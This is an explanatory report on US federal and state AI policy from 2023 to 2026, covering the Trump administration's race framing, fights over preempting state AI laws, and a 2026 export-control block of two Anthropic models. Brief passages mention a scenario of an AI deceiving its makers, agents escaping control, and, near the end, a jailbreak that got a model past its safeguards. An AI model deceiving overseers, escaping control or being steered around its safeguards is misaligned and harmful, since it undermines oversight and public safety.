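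Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, spent months studying AI with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In the autumn of 2023, the four senators held nine "AI Insight Forums" with outside participants (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). They released a 31-page policy roadmap on May 15, 2024.

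The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. On regulation, it mostly asked committees to examine how existing laws apply to AI. In *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". The roadmap was only advice to Senate committees, but it came from a group that included the senator who largely controlled which bills reached a vote.

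In November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, by which it meant AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The commission is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. Under the proposal, made in its annual report, the government would offer multiyear contracts and funding to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

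The commission proposed no limit on the size or capability of the resulting systems. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI-related goods the highest priority rating, which would put government orders for them ahead of other customers' orders. That rating system comes from the Defense Production Act, which Biden had also used to make companies report their training runs. Congress did not create the programme before Biden left office.

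## The Trump administration's turn to winning the race, 2025

In its first year, President Trump's second administration ended the requirement to report large training runs and made American dominance in AI the stated goal of federal policy. Its main strategy document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, does not mention a pause. Vice President JD Vance was asked about a pause in a May 2025 interview and said he did not know whether the government could pause, because China might continue.

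### The January orders

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed its replacement, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The new order gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. In that plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the advisers described the order as a call to "retain dominance in this global race".

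The repeal did not remove any limit on training, but it ended the company reports that had given the government advance notice of the next generation of models. The White House objected more to the regulation that might follow than to the reports themselves, writing that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That fear had some basis, since Biden had asked for advice on regulating the training of some dangerous models.

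### Vance in Paris

Vance presented the new policy on February 11 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to Reuters, adding that his subject was "AI opportunity". The Journal reported that he also said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance argued that restricting AI just as it was taking off would unfairly protect the companies already leading the market and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations." He had made the point about market leaders as a senator. In a 2024 profile for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nicholas Welch quotes him telling a Senate hearing that technology executives who warned of AI's dangers might benefit from the rules they were asking for.

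This objection is stronger against licensing than against a pause. A small firm may struggle to afford a licence, but a halt to the largest training runs would restrict the leading companies first and give smaller ones time to catch up.

Vance acknowledged near the end of his remarks that some safety concerns remained, but he wanted governments to focus on the opportunity (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). He also promised to stop hostile governments from stealing American AI and chips and to block them from acquiring threatening AI capabilities, so his opposition to restricting AI development did not extend to America's adversaries. He refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025).

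### The AI Action Plan

The White House released the plan on July 23 at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race". According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the 28-page plan contains more than 90 policy actions, and its main drafter was Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The signatories were Michael Kratsios, who led that office; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

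The plan created no duties for developers, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classifies it as applying mainly to the government. Trump signed three executive orders to accompany it, covering AI exports, permits for data centres, and ideological bias in the AI models that agencies buy.

The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

Much of the first pillar, on innovation, is about removing rules. The White House told agencies to find and revise or repeal any that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". It also wanted a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to check whether they relied on theories of liability that burdened AI companies. Agencies would consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding, a milder measure than the moratorium on state laws that some Republicans wanted.

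The White House also encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It saw "geostrategic value" in them because they might become global standards, but it let developers decide whether to release their models. This policy would make a later pause harder to enforce, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied, and those people could keep improving it while the largest training runs were on hold.

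Trump's advisers conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." They proposed a research program, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, on explaining models' outputs, controlling AI systems and making them resistant to attack. The White House treated this lack of understanding as an obstacle to using AI in defense and other work where lives are at stake, while the signatories of the 2023 letter had treated it as a reason to stop.

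The second pillar of America's AI Action Plan, on infrastructure, was meant to increase the computing power available for AI. Under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!", the White House proposed exempting many data-centre projects from detailed environmental review, opening federal land to them, and preventing power plants from closing too early. It also proposed standards for high-security data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. The plan set no limit on computing power and treated slow permits and scarce electricity as problems to solve.

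Under the third pillar, international diplomacy and security, the United States would sell allies its "full AI technology stack", from chips to finished applications, so that they did not turn to rivals. It would also tighten export controls on adversaries and add new ones on components of chipmaking machines. If allies sold adversaries what American firms could not, the United States would pressure those allies with tariffs or with rules covering foreign goods made using American technology.

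The White House wanted to explore features in advanced chips that could confirm which country they were in, so that it could catch smugglers. The plan also told intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign frontier AI projects. Both measures could help verify a reciprocal pause, because each side would need to know where the other's chips were and what its laboratories were doing. However, the White House proposed them to help the United States compete, and the plan does not propose talks with China about AI risk.

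Trump's advisers also complained that too many efforts at the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and other international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. They still wanted American diplomats to work within these bodies and argue for rules that favoured innovation and countered authoritarian influence.

Under the third pillar, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, would also test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would work "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the plan specifies no test result that would delay a release or a training run. The plan's firmest safety measure would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers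 that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce the requirement.

The White House did not mention a pause or a cap on American AI development in the plan, even to reject one. It also did not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence. The plan's instructions to speed up construction and remove rules are incompatible with a unilateral pause, but the plan does not address what the administration would do if China offered to stop too.

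### Vance's answer on a pause

Vance had come closer to that question two months before the plan, in a podcast interview in Rome with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Earlier in the interview, Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs, arguing that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work. He worried more about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots, and about a world where nobody's bank account was secure.

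He also said he had read a paper by a recent guest on the podcast. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, identifies the paper as "AI 2027", a scenario in which an advanced AI deceives its makers and an oversight committee has to choose whether to halt or keep racing.

Douthat then asked whether the US government was capable of "taking a pause" if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, partly because of the arms race. "If we take a pause," he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China did not, he feared, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

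Douthat asked about what the government could do in an emergency, not whether a pause would be wise in 2025 or whether Vance would support the six-month halt proposed two years earlier. Vance could therefore answer "I don't know" without contradicting his Paris speech, in which he opposed restricting a technology that was just taking off.

Vance did not flatly rule out a pause, even a unilateral one. The only reason he gave for doubt was that China might keep going. That is a strong reason against a unilateral pause, but it would not apply if China also stopped and the United States could confirm it.

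However, he did not endorse a reciprocal pause, say that the United States should propose one to China, or specify what evidence of Chinese compliance would satisfy him. He would presumably want very strong evidence, since he thought that misjudging China could end in enslavement. His answer was also an unscripted remark, not a statement of policy.

Vance then changed the subject to Pope Leo XIV. He said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the changes AI would bring, but that the Catholic Church was. Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) also includes these remarks.

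Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster technological progress, concluded from the exchange that American companies should keep pushing forward without a pre-emptive pause. But he also wanted the AI powers to start talking at once about how each might act as superintelligence approached. Such talks would let a government prepare for a deal while still racing. He cited the Cold War as a precedent, when leaders in Washington and Moscow were terrified of nuclear war and still misjudged each other's intentions.

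### Kratsios at the United Nations

Kratsios addressed the UN Security Council on September 24, 2025, in a debate on AI and international security. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he spoke after two people who wanted much more international cooperation. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the 2023 letter, told the council that scientists did not know how to build AI that would reliably follow instructions and do no harm. He called for better technology to verify agreements between countries that did not trust each other, like the technology governments had developed for nuclear weapons.

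Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, supported a central role for the United Nations and said that AI must remain under human control. He also criticized "artificially imposed technological barriers", a phrase that fits American export controls, though he did not name the United States.

Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He also said that ideological fixations on "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" endangered progress.

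The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* described Kratsios as rejecting any international oversight. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might not be part of any global agreement to deal with an AI disaster. Both readings are reasonable given the speech's tone, but Kratsios's words were narrower. He objected to control by international bodies, and he placed his hopes partly in "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and the sovereignty of nations. Two governments could agree on a reciprocal pause without giving an international body authority over either of them.

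His remark about existential risk is the bigger obstacle. In *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the think tank CSIS connects the administration's opposition to global rules with its doubts that AI poses risks large enough to need them. An official who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to give up anything to avoid it, even if China would do the same.

### The race argument

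Vance, Kratsios and the other officials never laid out their case against slowing down as a formal argument, but it rested on three beliefs: that the American lead in AI was real, that it would decide who held power, and that stopping would give that lead away.

The White House wrote that America was ahead in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models, and that the United States and its allies had near-monopolies on many parts of the chipmaking process. But it did not think the lead was large or secure, which made delay look more dangerous. It expected foreign adversaries to have the dangerous capabilities of American frontier models "in the near future", and it noted that China had rapidly expanded its electricity grid while American capacity had stagnated since the 1970s.

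The premise about power is both economic and military. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits." The advisers compared the contest to the space race. In a White House (2025) press release, Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" for the country's prosperity and security. Vance had a similar view of industry in general. Welch quotes him as saying that the lesson of the Second World War was that "military power is downstream of industrial power." *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" in September 2026.

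The third premise, which Vance raised with Douthat, is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones do not, the United States will lose some or all of its lead and the power that comes with it. National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV and JD Vance Open a New Chapter* summarizes a similar warning from Vance that less benign countries such as China will push AI forward if the United States does not.

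If the premises are true, they make a strong case against a long unilateral pause. They do not rule out a reciprocal pause, because the United States could keep its lead if both sides stopped. To reject a reciprocal pause, an official would also need to argue that China would refuse it or cheat without being caught. Vance only asked whether China would stop, and his colleagues did not make either argument in the Action Plan or at the Security Council.

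The case against a short pause in frontier training is also weaker. The White House wrote in the plan that the bottleneck to AI's full potential was "not necessarily the availability of models" but slow adoption, especially by large organisations. If so, much of the economic benefit would come from using existing models better, which companies could continue to do during a halt to new training runs. The White House would probably have answered that adoption was not enough, since it also insisted that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world".

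### What carried over from Biden

Much of this reasoning was already in Biden's policy. His executive order and 2024 national security memorandum were both meant to keep the American lead in AI. John Sherman at the Pentagon had made Vance's point about foreign rivals in 2023.

Several Biden administration policies also continued. Both administrations wanted faster permits for data centres, relied on companies to cooperate with pre-release testing, and used export controls to keep advanced chips from China. Neither restricted the release of open weights. According to Welch, Vance had called the CHIPS Act, the 2022 Biden-era law that subsidized American chip factories, "a great piece of legislation".

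The two administrations disagreed about how much oversight was compatible with staying ahead in AI. Biden thought companies could report their largest training runs and still lead the world, whereas Trump's advisers saw the reporting requirement as a step towards stifling regulation. The administrations also treated allies differently. Biden's diffusion rule would have limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy, while Trump's Action Plan promised American AI to every country willing to join an American-led alliance.

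The Biden and Trump administrations differed less on China than it seems. Biden's officials talked to China about AI risk but refused to bargain over export controls. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argued after leaving office for managed competition with China rather than a Cold War-style arms race or an attempt at a grand bargain. A reciprocal pause would be close to a grand bargain, so his approach did not lead directly to a pause either, though it kept open a channel through which the two governments could have discussed one.

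The administrations also differed on which dangers to test for. In 2024, Biden told government testers to check whether frontier models could behave maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The Action Plan called for testing American models for risks involving cyberattacks, weapons and security vulnerabilities, but did not list those two risks, which are among the main reasons people give for wanting a pause.

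## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to block state AI laws through a budget bill, the annual defense bill, an executive order, lawsuits and new legislation. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the proposed bans on state AI laws. None of the main state frontier AI laws pauses or caps training, but several of the federal proposals would have prevented a state from doing either.

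### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid act of Congress overrides, or preempts, any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state laws expressly, by naming the kinds it wants to displace. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* explains that the reach of an express preemption clause depends on its wording and how courts read it.

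A president cannot preempt state laws by executive order. He can ask a court to strike a law down, for example because it burdens interstate commerce too heavily, or try to withhold federal money from states whose laws he dislikes. Trump turned to both methods after Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's "big, beautiful bill" on taxes and spending. The ban would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*.

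Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, championed the moratorium in the Senate. His committee's version kept the ten-year term but tied it to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

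Senate Democrats were united against the moratorium. Most Republican governors also opposed it and sent Congress a letter led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, according to the Nashville radio station WPLN. Parents of children who had died after online harms lobbied senators to remove it. The Republicans in Congress who objected argued that it would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported. Only a handful of Republicans in Congress objected, but the party's Senate majority was so slim that their opposition was enough to block the moratorium.

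Cruz tried to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about the ban's effect on state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. They agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal fell apart during the Senate's all-night voting session, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Cruz said that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily if Blackburn had not backed out, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Blackburn cited "problems with the language".

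Blackburn then joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to strike the moratorium completely (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). The amendment passed 99–1 early on July 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

The margin overstates how much senators disliked preemption. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, and Blackburn had been willing to accept a five-year ban just days earlier. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had little to gain by voting to keep a provision that was going to fail.

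### The defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn to limit state AI regulation, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual bill to which members often attach unrelated proposals. That attempt also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded in early December that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure.

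The coalitions were much the same as in the summer, but preemption was harder to pass. The budget bill had needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while the defense bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans could not pass it without Democratic votes.

### The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

With no federal ban on state AI laws, three large states adopted laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois's signed SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws are mainly about transparency. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) set out their main terms.

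| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
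| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two laws, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories.

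In the safety frameworks, companies explain how they will keep their models from causing a catastrophe. The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) gives biological attacks, power outages and large-scale hacks as examples. Each company writes its own framework, and the Illinois auditor checks whether the company is following its own policies. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as the one in Biden's revoked order, and crossing either one triggers disclosure requirements. A developer that publishes its framework and reports its incidents can train a model of any size.

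These laws could enforce a pause only if a company had already promised one. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company whose framework pledged to stop training at some level of danger would risk a fine if it continued. However, the company could revise the framework to remove the pledge.

### Trump's order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, soon after the attempt to preempt state AI laws through the defense bill failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it, he called for a single "minimally burdensome national standard" and directed his administration to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress passed such a standard.

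Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.

The only state law Trump named was a Colorado act against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI-assisted decisions that disadvantage protected groups. But two other instructions directly concerned the frontier laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards. Since SB 53 and the RAISE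 Act mostly require reporting and disclosure, such a standard could have overridden most of both laws.

The order did not itself cancel any state law. State requirements remain in effect until someone successfully challenges them, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order.

### Lawsuits and broadband money

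In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI discrimination law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department argued the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it would make developers discriminate by race, sex and religion. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ joins xAI in lawsuit challenging Colorado AI Act*.

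*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the administration's July proposal on state AI laws singled out Colorado's AI law, which the state had already repealed. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but the Associated Press found that governors in several states had already blocked broad AI bills because they thought them too hard on the industry.

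In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, in its fight against a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The White House had promised not to target state laws that protect consumers and children, and the Minnesota ban seems very close to that category.

The Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had given no sign that it would challenge a state AI law in court. That is accurate only for suits the government files itself, since the Justice Department had joined xAI's case two months earlier. Neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota law regulates the training of frontier models.

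The threat to broadband money was potentially larger. Trump's condition applied to the money from the $42.45 billion federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program that states do not spend on building networks. One analyst put that amount at more than $22 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Some Missouri legislators hesitated to advance an AI bill because their state stood to lose $900 million.

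The condition's legality is uncertain. The legal-affairs site Lawfare notes that Trump relied on the parts of the broadband statute about approving states' plans and how they may use the money. Congress wrote that statute in 2021 to extend internet access and did not make the funds depend on a state's AI policy. Trump seems to have allowed for a challenge, since his order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

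In practice, the administration mostly kept states waiting. About $20 billion was still on hold on June 30, when the official in charge promised new guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, 2026, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*). In early September her agency indicated that further guidance was not coming soon, according to the headline of Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

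Missouri's hesitation was unusual. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them. Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, described the state to the Associated Press as "pretty independent."

### The White House framework and the bills of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page set of recommendations for a national AI law. It wrote that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, called the proposal "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech". The progressive news site Common Dreams quotes both statements.

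States would also have been unable to penalise developers when other people used their models to break the law, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. They would have kept general laws protecting children and consumers, control over their own use of AI, and the power to decide where data centres may go. The White House wanted federal security agencies to be able to evaluate advanced AI systems but opposed creating a new AI regulator. PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reported that the framework did not address the most catastrophic risks, such as AI agents escaping control, and that some safety advocates hoped Blackburn and other influential Republicans would insist on protections against them.

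Blackburn, who had led the revolt against the 2025 moratorium, was by then negotiating the terms of a national law. She had released her own draft two days earlier. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft largely matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. The draft would also have repealed Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

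In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts published a 269-page draft bill on June 4. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also have required audits of leading developers twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft within days (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

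Obernolte followed on July 23 with the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on the largest developers. Trahan and Republican Scott Franklin of Florida co-sponsored it. The bill would create national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). California, New York and Illinois had already imposed much the same duties.

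Senators Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026) relays a Reuters account of the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let companies challenge blocked releases in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

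This would have been a much stronger federal power than anything in Biden's order, but it covered only release, not training.

In mid-September, Gold (2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*) still considered these talks the most likely route to AI legislation that year. By September 29 they had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote on changes to the bill would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation, so he might have vetoed a bill that reached him.

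### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling the same model nationwide should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result "confusing, contradictory, and costly" in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. Trump's order adds that the burden is worst for start-ups and that delay could make the country lose its race with foreign adversaries.

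Another objection to state laws is that if one large state writes strict rules, developers may follow them everywhere, even though Americans in other states had no vote on them. In a letter quoted by S&P Global, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy warned that the RAISE Act would make New York a "de facto national regulator".

The argument about start-ups is weak against the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with very large revenues. The patchwork argument is also weaker against these laws because Illinois borrowed from California and New York, so a company that meets the strictest version of each duty will satisfy most of the other versions. The patchwork argument is more convincing for the many state laws on hiring, chatbots and other everyday uses, which vary more and affect smaller firms.

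Critics reply that preempting state laws without setting a federal standard would leave no rules at all. Just Security notes that the White House framework would impose duties on AI developers only to protect children. It would not require safety evaluations of frontier models before release, and it would displace the state laws that require frontier developers to report on safety. In response to the claim that AI development is a national matter, the article argues that this is a reason for Congress to regulate it, not to stop states from doing so.

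That reply works against the 2025 moratorium and the White House framework, which offered little or nothing in exchange for preemption, but not against the 2026 House and Senate proposals, which paired preemption with federal duties. The dispute over those proposals was whether the federal rules were strong enough to justify losing the state ones. From a safety advocate's point of view, the Senate plan's rules might well have been strong enough, because none of the three state frontier laws lets a state block a model's release on safety grounds.

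### Whether a state could impose a pause

Unless federal law prevents it, a state could try to ban training runs above a certain size within its borders, but a company could avoid the ban by training in another state. To prevent that, the state could forbid the sale of any model trained above the limit, wherever the training took place. Few developers would want to give up customers in California or New York, so a sales ban in either could have effects nationwide.

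The developer would probably sue, arguing that the state was regulating beyond its borders. Under the Pike test, a court asks whether the burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs the benefits to the state. California won a similar case in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to its ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers raise most of those pigs elsewhere. A training cap would be harder to defend because it touches on national security, but the state might still win.

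Most of the federal proposals would have blocked this option. A state ban on large training runs is plainly a regulation of AI development, which the White House wanted to prohibit and the June House draft would have frozen for three years. A sales ban might look like regulation of a product's use instead, though Just Security warns that courts would struggle to tell the two apart. A sales ban would be vulnerable either way, because the White House also wanted to stop states from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI.

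States would still have had one tool, because the White House said they should keep control over where data centres are built. A state could refuse to approve the large clusters that frontier training requires, but companies could still use existing clusters or build elsewhere.

The Republicans who broke with the White House were not asking for a pause or cap on AI development. Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, and Sanders wanted to protect states' rights. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, came closest to the language of the pause movement. She celebrated the 99–1 vote by writing that "humans are safe for now", but she praised federalism in the same sentence. The coalition against preemption may therefore split over a proposal to stop AI companies from training models.

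Preemption would not necessarily hinder a reciprocal pause with China. A pause in California alone would give Beijing no reason to stop. A president who wanted a deal might prefer a single national rule, because China would then need to trust only one American regulator. But such a rule would require Congress to give the federal government power over AI training, and none of the preemption proposals did that.

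## Federal orders and requests to stop specific AI work, 2026

The Trump administration moved to stop particular AI work at least twice in 2026. In June, it issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline until the end of the month. That autumn, the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked leading AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption. Neither step restricted the training of new models.

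### The block on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, the US government directed the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day.

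The Commerce Department issued the directive under export-control law, which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when that person is in the United States. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic disabled them for all customers. It said this was necessary to ensure compliance, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. The models were offline within seven hours, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic's other models remained available.

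In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. It advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality. A company with such checks could respond to a similar order by cutting off only foreign nationals.

The government did not explain the danger in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to make Fable 5 ignore its safeguards. Chow also reported that officials had found ways around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the government described the method only verbally, and it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities,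 and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify them without a jailbreak.

Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would and had never promised that the model was impossible to jailbreak. It planned to keep most jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch attackers through monitoring. It kept customer data for 30 days for that monitoring. Under that approach, a narrow jailbreak is no reason to withdraw a model. Anthropic warned that the government's standard, if applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

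This account comes from a company defending its product. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the company's best argument, because blocking one model achieves little if people can get the same help from another. But the comparison covers only the flaws in the demonstration, and officials may have feared that the same technique would work on harder targets.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the national security concerns and that Anthropic had worked with the government in the meantime. The decision does not show who was right about the jailbreak, because officials may have decided either that it was minor or that Anthropic had done enough.

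### Voluntary review and the power to block

Trump also signed an executive order in June 2026 that let companies choose whether to submit their models for government review before release. The government could still use a different power to get a model withdrawn after launch, as it did when it blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It blocked Fable 5 even though it had helped to test the model's safeguards only weeks earlier.

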